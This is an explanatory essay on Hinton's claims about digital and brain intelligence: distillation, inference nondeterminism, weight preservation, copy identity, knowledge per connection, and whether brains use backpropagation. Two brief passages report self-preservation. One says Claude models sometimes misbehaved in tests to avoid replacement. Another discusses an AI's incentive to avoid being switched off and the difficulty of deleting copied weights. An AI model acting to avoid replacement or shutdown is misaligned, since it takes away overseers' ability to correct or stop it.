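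The student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers. In Hinton's example, a network given a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot". The student can learn from this that BMWs are more like garbage trucks than carrots, which it could not learn from the label "BMW" alone. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean tested how much information these probabilities can convey. They distilled a network that recognised handwritten digits into a smaller one, and removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected the student's tendency to answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

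Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process", which is certainly true between people, who have to teach in sentences. A digital teacher, as he pointed out in the Queen's University lecture, can supply 32,000 probabilities for every token. But an analog teacher could output all its probabilities too, so mortal machines might teach one another much faster than people do. They still couldn't match copying a file, which takes minutes and reproduces every weight exactly.

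### Same weights, different answers

According to Brown's report of EmTech, copies of a model on different hardware "do exactly the same thing". The copies have identical weights but often give different answers, even when the program always picks the most probable token instead of choosing at random.

The cause is rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1. A network does sums like these billions of times, and different chips add the numbers in different orders.

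Such errors usually don't affect the output, but they can when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another, it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. Once one token differs, the model is continuing a different text, so the rest of the two answers can be very different.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models in 12 set-ups, varying the type of chip, the number of chips and how many questions the model processed together. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or about three problems. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation was only about one point. The variation on the competition disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds much more finely.

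Even a single machine can answer the same prompt differently from one minute to the next. A server processes several users' requests as a batch, and batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes this explanation to Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who found that the calculation can be exactly repeatable for a given batch. However, users don't control which batch their request joins. The lab rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on that work in SGLang, a program for serving models.

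Getting identical results from different kinds of chip is harder. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, fixed the order of every addition in a network's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Three generations of Nvidia chip then gave the same results, bit for bit, in all seven test cases. With the method Yuan's team had proposed, none of the seven cases matched across all three chips, though the differences were tiny. Cooper and colleagues did not change other parts of the network, such as attention, so those could still vary.

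They also traced some differences to the date rather than to arithmetic. One model's standard instructions include the current date, and when tests ran past midnight, the new date alone made answers differ on as many as 37.6 per cent of prompts.

None of this weakens Hinton's claim much, although "exactly the same thing" is true of the weights and only approximately true of the behaviour. Rounding errors affect one answer and leave the stored weights unchanged, so they don't build up from one conversation to the next. People also answer the same question differently on different days, and nobody concludes that they have lost their knowledge. Engineers can remove most of the variation if they accept slower computing.

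### Who keeps the weights

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) objects that all computation is mortal, because software is "nothing more than the configuration of hardware". Each running copy does end when its machine stops, but Hinton's argument requires only that the pattern survive. A novel is also nothing more than ink on paper, yet it survives a fire if a library has another copy.

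That pattern needs people to maintain the weights, the program that uses them, a machine that can run the program, and a supply of electricity. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Running the model takes far more hardware, since the weights alone would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each.

Companies therefore retire models by no longer running them, usually without erasing anything. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days because many people objected, and removed it again in February 2026. Users who were attached to the model took little comfort in OpenAI still having it on disk.

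In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they express about future models, but did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and tests in which Claude models had sometimes misbehaved to avoid replacement. The company did not promise to keep every model running, because the cost rises with the number of models. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users.

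A model is far from immortal if its weights are preserved only by a promise that lasts as long as the company that made it. Models whose weights anyone can download are more likely to survive, because they don't depend on one owner.

### Whether a restarted model is the same individual

Suppose Anthropic reloads a retired model in 2050. Its weights are unchanged, so it has the same general knowledge and manner as before. But because those weights stayed fixed after release, what it learned about a particular user was only in the text of their conversations, or in notes the company stored separately. If those files are gone, the restarted model has no memory of anyone it talked to. If they survive, the program can feed the old text back in and, apart from small rounding differences, the model can continue a conversation where it stopped, which no person can do after dying.

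The company could do this a thousand times at once, which raises a problem the philosopher Bernard Williams described in 1957. In his example, a man called Charles wakes up with the character of Guy Fawkes and what seem to be Fawkes's memories. If this makes him Fawkes, then the same change in his brother Robert would make Robert Fawkes too. But Charles and Robert would then be one person, and they plainly aren't. The same problem arises for two copies of a chatbot, one talking to a user in Paris and the other to a user in Tokyo.

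In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit agreed that one person can't be identical to two successors, but argued that what matters in survival is the right kind of continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. These could continue in two people at once. On this view, a restarted model preserves much of what matters if its conversations are restored with it and less if they aren't, and there may be no further fact about whether it is really the same one.

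One could also say that the individual is the model itself, and that each copy is an instance of it, as each performance of a symphony is an instance of the same work. On that view Hinton's claim is true, but digital minds are immortal in the way a symphony is. If the individual is a single conversation, most digital minds last a few minutes.

Hinton says that immortality may give digital beings "a different outlook on life", but it would do so only if a system identified with its weights. A system that cared about finishing its present conversation would not be reassured to know that its weights file was safe.

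### Mortality, life and consciousness

Ororbia and Friston have turned Hinton's engineering term, "mortal computation", into a theory of living minds. They argue that intelligent behaviour is inseparable from the effort to keep existing in surroundings that threaten that existence. On their account, a living thing has to maintain the boundary between itself and the world, and the prospect of death gives it a reason to act. They suggest that machines with the full range of human abilities may have to be mortal too. The theory may still be right about living things, but its suggestion about machines is harder to believe now than it was in 2023, because the systems that have since solved famous mathematical problems are all immortal in Hinton's sense.

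Kleiner uses Hinton's concept of mortal computation to argue against machine consciousness. He starts from computational functionalism, the view that having an experience consists in performing a certain computation. Every system that has the experience must then perform that computation. If the computation were an ordinary program, he argues, each of these systems would have to be able to carry out the program's basic instructions. But some animals are presumably conscious, and nobody can program them. He concludes that the computation must be mortal rather than an ordinary program. Kleiner takes this as an initial reason to think that no current AI is conscious, though he allows that digital machines might somehow realise a mortal computation. Hinton, who thinks some chatbots already have subjective experience, would presumably disagree.

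The step about basic instructions is the weak one. A circuit that can only add numbers can't run programs, but it gets the same totals as a laptop adding the same numbers. An animal's neurons might likewise carry out a computation that a laptop could perform by other steps.

### What immortality adds to the danger

Copying makes a dangerous system harder to get rid of. A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to send over a link of ten gigabits a second, and anyone who wanted to destroy the model would have to find every disk that held it. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded. Partly for this reason, *Cognitive Silicon* (2025) proposes tying an AI's knowledge to its hardware, so that perfect cloning is impossible and the system can't multiply without limit. The system would lose the fast sharing that Hinton thinks makes digital intelligence superior, and few companies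 would give that up voluntarily. It could also still pass on much of its knowledge through distillation.

However, a copied file is harmless until someone or something runs it. Running a large model takes expensive processors and a lot of power, which are much easier to detect than a disk.

Immortality doesn't give a system a motive to take control. If Ororbia and Friston are right, mortal machines might have a stronger motive, because a drive to survive would be part of their design. A digital system's incentive to avoid being switched off comes from its unfinished task, so storing its weights safely doesn't remove that incentive.

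The same property also helps the people in charge. They can run one model through thousands of tests, go back to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly, and switch a system off without losing it for good. A developer who suspects a fault therefore doesn't need to be certain before shutting a model down.

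## Do chatbots hold more knowledge per connection than brains?

Hinton thinks that a neural network stores what it learns more efficiently than a brain does. He told *60 Minutes* that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet a chatbot "knows far more than you do". In CBS News' transcript, he says this suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

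Hinton didn't quantify "far more" in that broadcast, but he had given figures five months earlier. At EmTech, according to paserbyp's transcript, he said that models like GPT-4 probably knew about 1,000 times as much as a person. A few days later he told Amanpour and Company that it was "thousands of times more". If a model has a hundredth of a brain's connections and 1,000 times its knowledge, it holds 100,000 times as much per connection. Hinton didn't do this calculation in either interview.

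Hinton had been comparing the sizes of neural networks and brains for years. In 2016, in U of T News' *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he said it was hard to train more than a billion weights, about as many as in a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. He added that if networks had a better learning rule than the brain, a trillion weights might be enough to beat a brain with "about a thousand trillion". In a 2020 interview with MIT Technology Review, he compared GPT-3's 175 billion weights with the brain's 100 trillion synapses and took the difference as a reason to build bigger networks. By 2023, he saw a similar difference as evidence that networks were already better, because chatbots knew so much with far fewer connections.

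The figure for the brain's synapses had meanwhile dropped tenfold, which is within the uncertainty. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) gives a range of 10 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

### What a weight can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and trained language models on their biographies. A program randomly chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and the employer determined the city of work. Because the researchers knew the odds of each choice, they could calculate exactly how much information the biographies contained. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a model that can correctly give someone's birth date has stored about 16 bits, or 16 yes-or-no answers. The five random facts total about 47 bits per person.

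The models could store at most about 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a network with 100 million weights could store the facts about roughly 4 million of these people. The limit was nearly the same across network sizes and designs. The models could both recite the facts and use them to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 7 billion weights could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

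The models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, they stored only 1 bit per weight. When useless tokens outnumbered useful ones by seven to one, the capacity for useful facts at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2. Chatbots learn from web text with plenty of junk in it, so they probably store less than the maximum.

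Other experiments give different numbers. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on random strings, which contain no pattern and so can only be memorised. They calculated how much the trained networks shortened a description of the strings, and got about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing the weights at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight. A trillion weights can therefore hold roughly 1 to 4 trillion bits, depending on what the network has to learn.

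### What a synapse can store, and what people remember

Researchers can't measure a brain's capacity by training it on invented biographies until it is full, so Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) took another approach in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. They examined electron-microscope images of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. In a few places, one nerve fibre had made two synapses on the same branch of the same neuron. Both synapses had received the same signals, so if experience sets a synapse's strength precisely, the two should be equally strong.

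In 17 such pairs, the volumes typically varied by only about 8 per cent, although the largest synapses in the tissue were 60 times the size of the smallest. That allows about 26 distinguishable sizes. Because size correlates closely with strength, the team estimated that a synapse can store 4.7 bits (2 to the power 4.7 is about 26).

At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses would hold 470 trillion bits, more than 200 times what a trillion weights hold at 2 bits each. But the synapse figure is based on the number of states a synapse can be in, and a 16-bit weight, which has about 65,000 possible states, stores only a few retrievable bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* also distinguishes between counting a synapse's states and measuring what a network of neurons can safely retrieve. The total may also leave out some of the brain's storage.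 *Cellular computation and cognition* argues that brains can store information in which neurons connect to which, so treating the wiring as fixed would give "a massive underestimate".

The psychologist Thomas Landauer measured what people remember instead of studying the brain's hardware. According to Merkle, he analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so even a vague memory counted. To allow for guessing, Landauer often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the information retained by the time spent learning it. The rate was close to 2 bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime, this adds up to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

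Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that Landauer's estimates drew a detailed critique, to which he replied. The title of Landauer (1988), *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*, states the main limitation of his estimates. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that knowing English takes about 12.5 million bits, or about 1 per cent of Landauer's total. Nearly all of those bits are for the meanings of words.

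With 2 bits per weight and Landauer's round figure of a billion bits, the comparison looks like this:

| | Chatbot | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Remembered information | 2 trillion bits | 1 billion bits |
| Per connection | 2 bits | 0.00001 bits |

The chatbot holds 2,000 times as much as the person, and 200,000 times as much per connection. Hinton's guess of "thousands of times" holds up surprisingly well for facts. The table slightly favours the chatbot, because the chatbot's figure is what its weights could hold under good conditions, while the person's is what people actually retained.

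### What the other synapses do

On these figures, a person has one bit of memory for every 100,000 synapses. If each synapse can store 4.7 bits, everything Landauer measured would fill about 0.0002 per cent of the brain's capacity. The rest is unlikely to be empty. People also use their brains to see, keep their balance, recognise voices and catch balls, and Merkle points out that Landauer didn't measure anything like learning to ride a bicycle. A chatbot that only handles text does none of this. Brains probably also need spare connections, since neurons die and synapses often fail to pass on a signal.

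A fairer calculation would divide what people remember by the number of synapses that store it, but nobody knows that number. If only one synapse in 1,000 stored memories, the chatbot's advantage per connection would fall from a factor of 200,000 to a factor of 200.

Marcus rejects the comparison, arguing that connections in chatbots are very different from those in brains, where it matters which of more than a thousand types of neuron a synapse joins. He is right that the exact ratio means little, but his objection doesn't favor the brain. If one synapse is equivalent to ten weights, the brain has the equivalent of 1,000 trillion weights and still remembers only a billion bits, so it looks even less efficient. He also objects that a chatbot's knowledge is patchy and mixed with inventions. The measurements of storage largely avoid this problem because they don't count confident wrong answers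 as knowledge.

### Bigger models, and which weights to count

A trillion weights is still about right for a large model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' sizes, but anyone can count the weights of a model that is free to download. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 such models. The largest had 1.6 trillion weights, or about one for every 60 synapses in a human brain.

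Most of the largest models send each token through only a few of their parts, called experts. A model's total weights include every expert, while its active weights are the ones that process a given token. The total is the better number for Hinton's comparison. Li asked the models 1,400 factual questions, ranging from famous facts to the research fields of little-known scientists, and found that total weights predicted a model's score much better than active weights. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments fit this finding. A model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than an ordinary network with the same total, although it used under 9 per cent of its weights at a time.

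Li also used the scores to estimate the sizes of closed models. Several are plausibly larger than any open one, but a model's true size could be three times the estimate or a third of it.

Another of Li's results bears directly on the idea of a "better way of getting knowledge into those connections". Developers have become very good at getting more reasoning out of fewer weights, and Li quotes an estimate that ability per weight doubles every three and a half months. Across 100 models with known release dates, however, the number of facts a model knew for its size hadn't measurably improved. Li's explanation is that arbitrary facts, unlike reasoning, can't be compressed. For example, storing the exact year a university was founded takes about 9 bits, even if the university is known to date from the last 500 years.

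Hinton says models store so much by compressing it. He told Hellermark that a model saves space by storing structure common to different things only once. His example was that GPT-4 could explain why a compost heap is like an atom bomb, since both involve a chain reaction. Compression of this kind surely helps with knowledge of how things work, but it helps much less with dates and names, which make up a good part of the knowledge that chatbots have and people lack.

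### More knowledge or more reading

When an interviewer at EmTech asked what he meant by a "better" learning algorithm, Hinton answered that it can pack more information into only a few connections. But the amount of information in each connection also depends on how much there was to learn.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day (a fairly generous assumption) takes in about 550 million words in 50 years. The model trained on about 20,000 times as many words. If it knows 2,000 times as much as the person, it learned about a tenth as much per word.

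A rough calculation shows how far this goes towards explaining the table. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that Wikipedia and the textbooks contain 20.5 billion words and fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is less than 0.7 bits per word. At that density, 550 million words contain at most about 375 million bits. A perfect learner with unlimited memory could get no more out of them. Now suppose that somebody trains a network with 100 trillion weights on those words alone. It would hold less than 0.000004 bits per weight, which is lower than the human figure in the table. (That figure is higher partly because Landauer included pictures and music.)

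Differences in size and in the amount of text taken in can therefore account for the entire gap, without assuming any difference in the learning algorithm. A network trained by backpropagation can store 2 bits per weight or almost nothing, depending on the amount of training text relative to its size. Any learner with a huge number of connections and a short life would be expected to store little knowledge per connection, as the brain does.

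### What a network learns from a child's share of words

A direct test is to give networks no more language than a child gets. In 2023, Alex Warstadt and colleagues organized the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for language models trained on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 13. A second track allowed 10 million. Much of the text was speech, including what adults say to children.

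The best entries did very well on grammar, where a model has to rate "the cats sleep" as more likely than "the cats sleeps". On the challenge's tests, they beat some models trained on trillions of words. Starting with simple sentences and moving on to harder ones, as parents supposedly do, was a popular idea but mostly didn't help. These results are evidence against the view that networks need impossible amounts of text to learn a language.

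But some of the successful entries went through their text hundreds of times, and no child hears every sentence that often. From 2025 the organisers allowed only ten passes. In 2024 the organisers added a test of basic knowledge about the world, and most entries did little better than guessing. A 13-year-old knows a great deal about the world after the same number of words, and some of that knowledge must come from outside language.

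### LeCun's four-year-old

Yann LeCun thinks nearly all human knowledge comes through the senses. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he estimated that a large language model trains on about 10 trillion tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read. He put the flow through the optic nerves at around 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, 50 times as much as the model. He concludes that machines will have to learn from video and other sensory data.

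The comparison depends heavily on how one counts. In later talks, LeCun assumed about 2 megabytes a second for the child and more text for the model, and the two totals came out roughly equal. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because a child looking at a nursery wall sees much the same thing from one moment to the next. Children who are blind from birth grow up to reason and talk as well as anyone, so other senses can largely replace whatever vision contributes.

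LeCun's argument is still a problem for Hinton's. If what a child sees counts as experience, brains don't learn from little data, and they must be storing a great deal that a quiz about facts wouldn't reveal. If it doesn't count, the child has had far less to learn from than the chatbot, which explains why the child knows fewer facts. Either way, the chatbot's store of facts doesn't show that its algorithm is better. Hinton partly agrees with LeCun, having told Hellermark that models need less language if they also learn from images and from handling objects.

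### Hinton's replies

Hinton acknowledges the difference in experience and says that brains and networks solve opposite problems. On a panel that AIhub transcribed, he treated each fixation of the eyes as one training example. People make perhaps 10 billion fixations in a lifetime and have 100 trillion synapses, so a brain can "burn" 10,000 synapses on each fixation. By contrast, the model that Morris and colleagues mention had 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight, which is far more text than it could store.

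This is a good description, but it undermines the inference. A learner with spare connections doesn't need to pack knowledge tightly into them, and may do better to use more of them if that lets it learn from fewer examples. Li cites work that shows some sign of this trade-off in artificial networks, in which models with 7 billion weights acquired facts more effectively than models with 1 billion. Hinton also told the panel that he had used backpropagation, with a few tricks, to train a network with the brain's ratio of connections to examples. For the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST, that ratio means at least 600 million weights. The same algorithm can therefore work both with many connections per example and with few.

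His second reply concerns speed of learning. People used to say that brains had some kind of magic because neural networks needed so much data, he told Heaven in an interview for *MIT Technology Review* in May 2023. He thought this argument failed for a language model that had already been trained, because "it can learn new tasks extremely quickly". A chatbot can often pick up a made-up word or an unfamiliar format from two or three examples. An adult who does the same has decades of experience to build on, so it seems fair to compare adults with trained models.

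The reply is a good argument against the view that machines can never learn from a few examples. It is weaker evidence about backpropagation, because a chatbot that learns from examples in its prompt doesn't change any weights. Backpropagation produced a system that can learn quickly, but it did so in small steps over trillions of tokens.

Evolution must have given the brain a head start too, but the human genome has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, far too little to specify 100 trillion synapses one by one. People may inherit a good learning procedure and a rough plan of the wiring. If so, Hinton would need to compare that procedure with backpropagation.

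Chatbots hold far more facts per connection than people, even if the estimates are off by a factor of ten or a hundred. That makes them better for someone who wants a store of written knowledge that fits on a few disks. Showing that their learning algorithm is better would require comparing a brain and a network with similar numbers of connections and similar experience. Results from BabyLM, the closest thing to such a test, suggest that people still learn more from each word. Hinton used to care most about that kind of efficiency. In 2016, when U of T News asked what excited him, he said he was looking for radically new networks that could "learn from far less data".

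## Does the brain learn by backpropagation?

Hinton's claim that machines have a better learning algorithm than the brain depends on the brain using a different one. Neuroscientists have several detailed proposals for how the brain learns, and in February 2026 *Nature* published recordings from mice that partly answer the question.

### The credit problem

A dart throw depends on a vast number of synapses, most of them many steps away from the arm muscles. If the dart lands too far to the left, strengthening any one synapse might correct the next throw, make it worse or do nothing, depending on all the connections further along. Yet a synapse can respond only to the chemicals and voltages around it. Neuroscientists call this the credit assignment problem. UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* compares synapses to ants, which do their own jobs without knowing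 the colony's goals.

One solution is to broadcast a single signal, such as a burst of dopamine, whenever things go well. Suppose 10,000 neurons each vary their activity slightly at random and the throw turns out better than usual. The signal reinforces what every neuron just did, although nearly half may have changed in the wrong direction. It takes many throws for the helpful changes to outweigh the unhelpful ones. Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, point out that this learning slows as the network grows, because each neuron's contribution gets harder to detect. Mark Harnett, a neuroscientist at MIT, calls it inefficient because "all the neurons and all the synapses basically get only one signal".

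Part of the songbird brain seems to have the wiring for this kind of trial and error. In *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025) used electron microscopes to map connections in Area X, a region involved in learning songs. In the model they tested, one set of nerve fibres carries random variations in the song and another carries its timing. If a variation sounds better than usual, the timing fibres' synapses that were active at that moment get stronger. The variation fibres mostly ended on the shafts of dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives signals, and the timing fibres mostly ended on the small spines that stick out from them. The model had predicted this, but anatomy alone can't show that birds learn this way.

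Backpropagation avoids the slow search by giving each neuron its own positive or negative error. Neuroscientists call such a set of individual signals "vectorized".

### Why neurons seem unable to do it

If a neuron excites an output neuron through a synapse of strength 0.8, backpropagation multiplies the output error by 0.8 to work out how much the first neuron contributed to it. But a synapse carries signals only one way, so the error needs a separate route back. That route must also have a strength of 0.8, and must change whenever the forward synapse does. Stephen Grossberg named this the weight transport problem. Lillicrap and colleagues say the chemical signals that travel backwards along nerve fibres are orders of magnitude too slow to carry the error. Many areas of the cortex have connections in both directions, but neuroscientists don't believe the strengths match synapse by synapse.

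Timing is another difficulty. A computer runs the network forward, stores the activity of every unit, and then sends the errors backward through it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) notes that the backward pass can't begin until the forward pass is complete, and that learning from a sequence requires a record of the network's state at every step. A brain has no obvious place to keep such a record, and people continue to see while they learn.

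Another problem is that errors can be negative, but a neuron can't fire fewer than zero pulses a second. An error signal that reaches a neuron may also change how it fires, and so disturb the signal it is passing forward. In an artificial network, the program stores activities and errors as separate numbers.

All of these are objections to exact backpropagation. A brain might get by with something rougher.

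### Random feedback

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the connections carrying errors back don't have to match the forward ones. They gave the feedback connections fixed, random weights. The forward weights adjusted until the random feedback became useful, so the researchers called the method feedback alignment.

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show how this happens. Its hidden activity is a × input, and its output is b × hidden activity. With a fixed feedback strength f, the rules are

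change in a = η × f × error × input

change in b = η × error × hidden activity

Backpropagation would use b where this method uses f. Let the input be 1, the target 1, f = 1 and η = 0.1, and start with a = 0 and b = −0.5. Since b is negative, a should fall, but the feedback raises it, and the output drops from 0 to −0.21, further from the target. The hidden activity is now positive, though, so the rule for b increases b. After ten updates b is positive, so the feedback has the right sign and the output rises to the target. If f had been −1, b would have stayed negative and the feedback would have had the right sign from the start.

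In a larger network, the feedback helps as long as it points within 90 degrees of the direction given by backpropagation. The angle starts at about 90 degrees and soon shrinks, though it never reaches zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1 per cent and backpropagation 2.4 per cent. When the researchers removed half the forward and half the feedback connections at random, the error rate was still only 2.4 per cent.

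In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Hinton, tested feedback alignment and a related method on ImageNet, which is much harder than recognizing digits. Both methods did far worse than backpropagation. Feedback alignment shows that a network can learn without matched connections, but it doesn't show that random ones would work well enough for a brain.

### Errors as changes in activity

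Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues suggested in *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020) that feedback from higher areas might instead nudge the activity of neurons lower down towards values that would have produced a better result. The change in a neuron's activity could then serve as its error, so a neuron could represent a negative error without a negative firing rate. If a neuron fires 20 pulses a second, feedback that raises this to 23 gives an error of +3, and feedback that lowers it to 17 gives an error of −3.

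For this to work, synapses must respond to how activity changes over a short time. *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, published in June 2026, describes its results as an "important first step" in testing whether they do.

Predictive coding is an older theory in which separate neurons carry the errors. Neurons in one area predict the activity in another, and error neurons signal the difference between the predicted and actual activity. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, cite responses to such mismatches in people, monkeys, mice and birds. Once activity in a predictive coding network has settled, errors pass between areas in the same pattern as in backpropagation.

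Max and colleagues built a simulated cortex along these lines, with error neurons in its upper layers and neurons that represent the world in the deeper layer 5. The cortex has six layers of cells, which are different from the layers of an artificial network. The simulated neurons run continuously, without separate forward and backward phases, and the two kinds don't need to be matched one to one. The researchers report that the model learns across many areas about as well as an ordinary artificial network, whereas rival models that compute errors inside dendrites failed beyond two areas. So a circuit made of roughly realistic parts can approximate backpropagation, but experiments would have to show whether the cortex contains that circuit.

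### Prospective configuration

While a predictive coding network settles, the activity of its hidden neurons shifts, so its weights don't change exactly as backpropagation would change them. Researchers who wanted to imitate backpropagation tried to suppress the shift. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues argue that the shift improves learning. In what they call prospective configuration, neurons first move to the activity they should have had, and then the weights change to make that activity more likely next time.

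Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of hearing the water but still expect to smell salmon.

In a network with one hidden unit and all weights and activities set to 1, the predictions for sound and smell are both 1, but the correct values are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound and the weight from the river to the hidden unit. With a step size of 0.1, both fall to 0.9. The sound prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the smell prediction also falls, to 0.9, although it was already correct.

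In prospective configuration, the hidden activity h first moves to the value that minimises the total squared error,

(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

where the terms are the mismatches with the river, the sound and the smell. The minimum is at h = 2/3. At that value the smell has an error too, because the network now predicts too little of it, so the weight to the smell goes up. With a step size of 0.25, which lowers the sound prediction to 0.81 as before, the smell prediction falls only to 0.97. The bear forgets much less about the salmon.

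Song and colleagues found the same advantage in larger tests. Prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when the network had to change its weights after every example, as an animal must, instead of averaging over a batch. It also did better when there were few examples, when the correct answers kept changing, and when the network had to alternate between two sets of clothing pictures without forgetting either. It also outperformed backpropagation on three standard reinforcement-learning tasks and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

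It also reproduced a result from an experiment in which people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it off course. The force usually pushed one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. Later, a single push in the "blue" direction on a red background changed how people moved on blue trials, as if the push had brought the blue situation to mind. A small network using prospective configuration did the same, because feedback activated its hidden unit for "blue". With backpropagation that unit stayed inactive, so none of the weights leading from it changed.

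These results support the idea that animals might do better with something other than backpropagation. They matter less for chatbots, whose developers can avoid most of these conditions by collecting more text, shuffling it and averaging over huge batches. The comparison with people also used only quite simple networks. Settling takes a lot of computation on ordinary computers, because the network has to adjust its activity many times before it can learn from an example.

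### Recordings from learning animals

The mouse study in *Nature* comes from Harnett's laboratory. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, starts from the difficulty that nobody knows which neurons help an animal do a task and which get in the way. The team solved this by designing a task in which they chose which neurons would help and which would hinder.

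The researchers chose eight or ten neurons in layer 5 of each mouse's retrosplenial cortex, near the back of the brain, and used a microscope to measure their activity as fluorescence. Activity in half of these neurons turned a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds got a drop of sugar water. All six mice learned the task, mainly by reducing activity in the neurons that turned the pattern away.

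The researchers also recorded from each neuron's upper dendrite, where feedback from other areas tends to arrive. The dendrite and the cell body were usually active together, so the team measured whether the dendrite responded more or less strongly than the cell body's activity would predict. In helpful neurons, the dendrite's response was relatively strong when the pattern was moving towards the target and relatively weak when it was moving away, while unhelpful neurons showed the reverse. This difference appeared in all six mice, whereas a single broadcast signal would have affected both groups alike.

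In other mice, the researchers used light to switch on cells that inhibit these dendrites. This eliminated the opposite signals and disrupted learning. This result is good evidence that the dendrites matter for learning, but it doesn't prove that losing the signals caused the disruption, because the treatment also made the neurons active less often.

Hinton says nobody knows how the brain determines which way to change its connections. The signals Francioni and colleagues reported are the best candidate so far in a living cortex, but they differ from textbook backpropagation because they followed whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. They might instead fit target propagation, in which neurons receive a target for their activity rather than an error. The experiment also didn't test the hardest part of the credit problem, which is working out errors for hidden units,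 as backpropagation does. The chosen neurons controlled the screen directly, so they were like a network's output units. Francioni and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether the signals pass from one level of the brain to the next.

Other recordings give reason for caution about calling dendritic activity an error signal. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, trained mice to lick a left or right spout after a sound, then moved both spouts so that the mice had to relearn the movement. The mice corrected only some of their mistakes. During learning, the upper dendrites of layer 5 neurons in the premotor cortex were more active specifically when a mouse corrected itself. An experimenter who saw only the corrected mistakes could easily have taken this activity for an error signal. The result doesn't contradict the one from Harnett's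 laboratory, because it comes from a different part of the brain.

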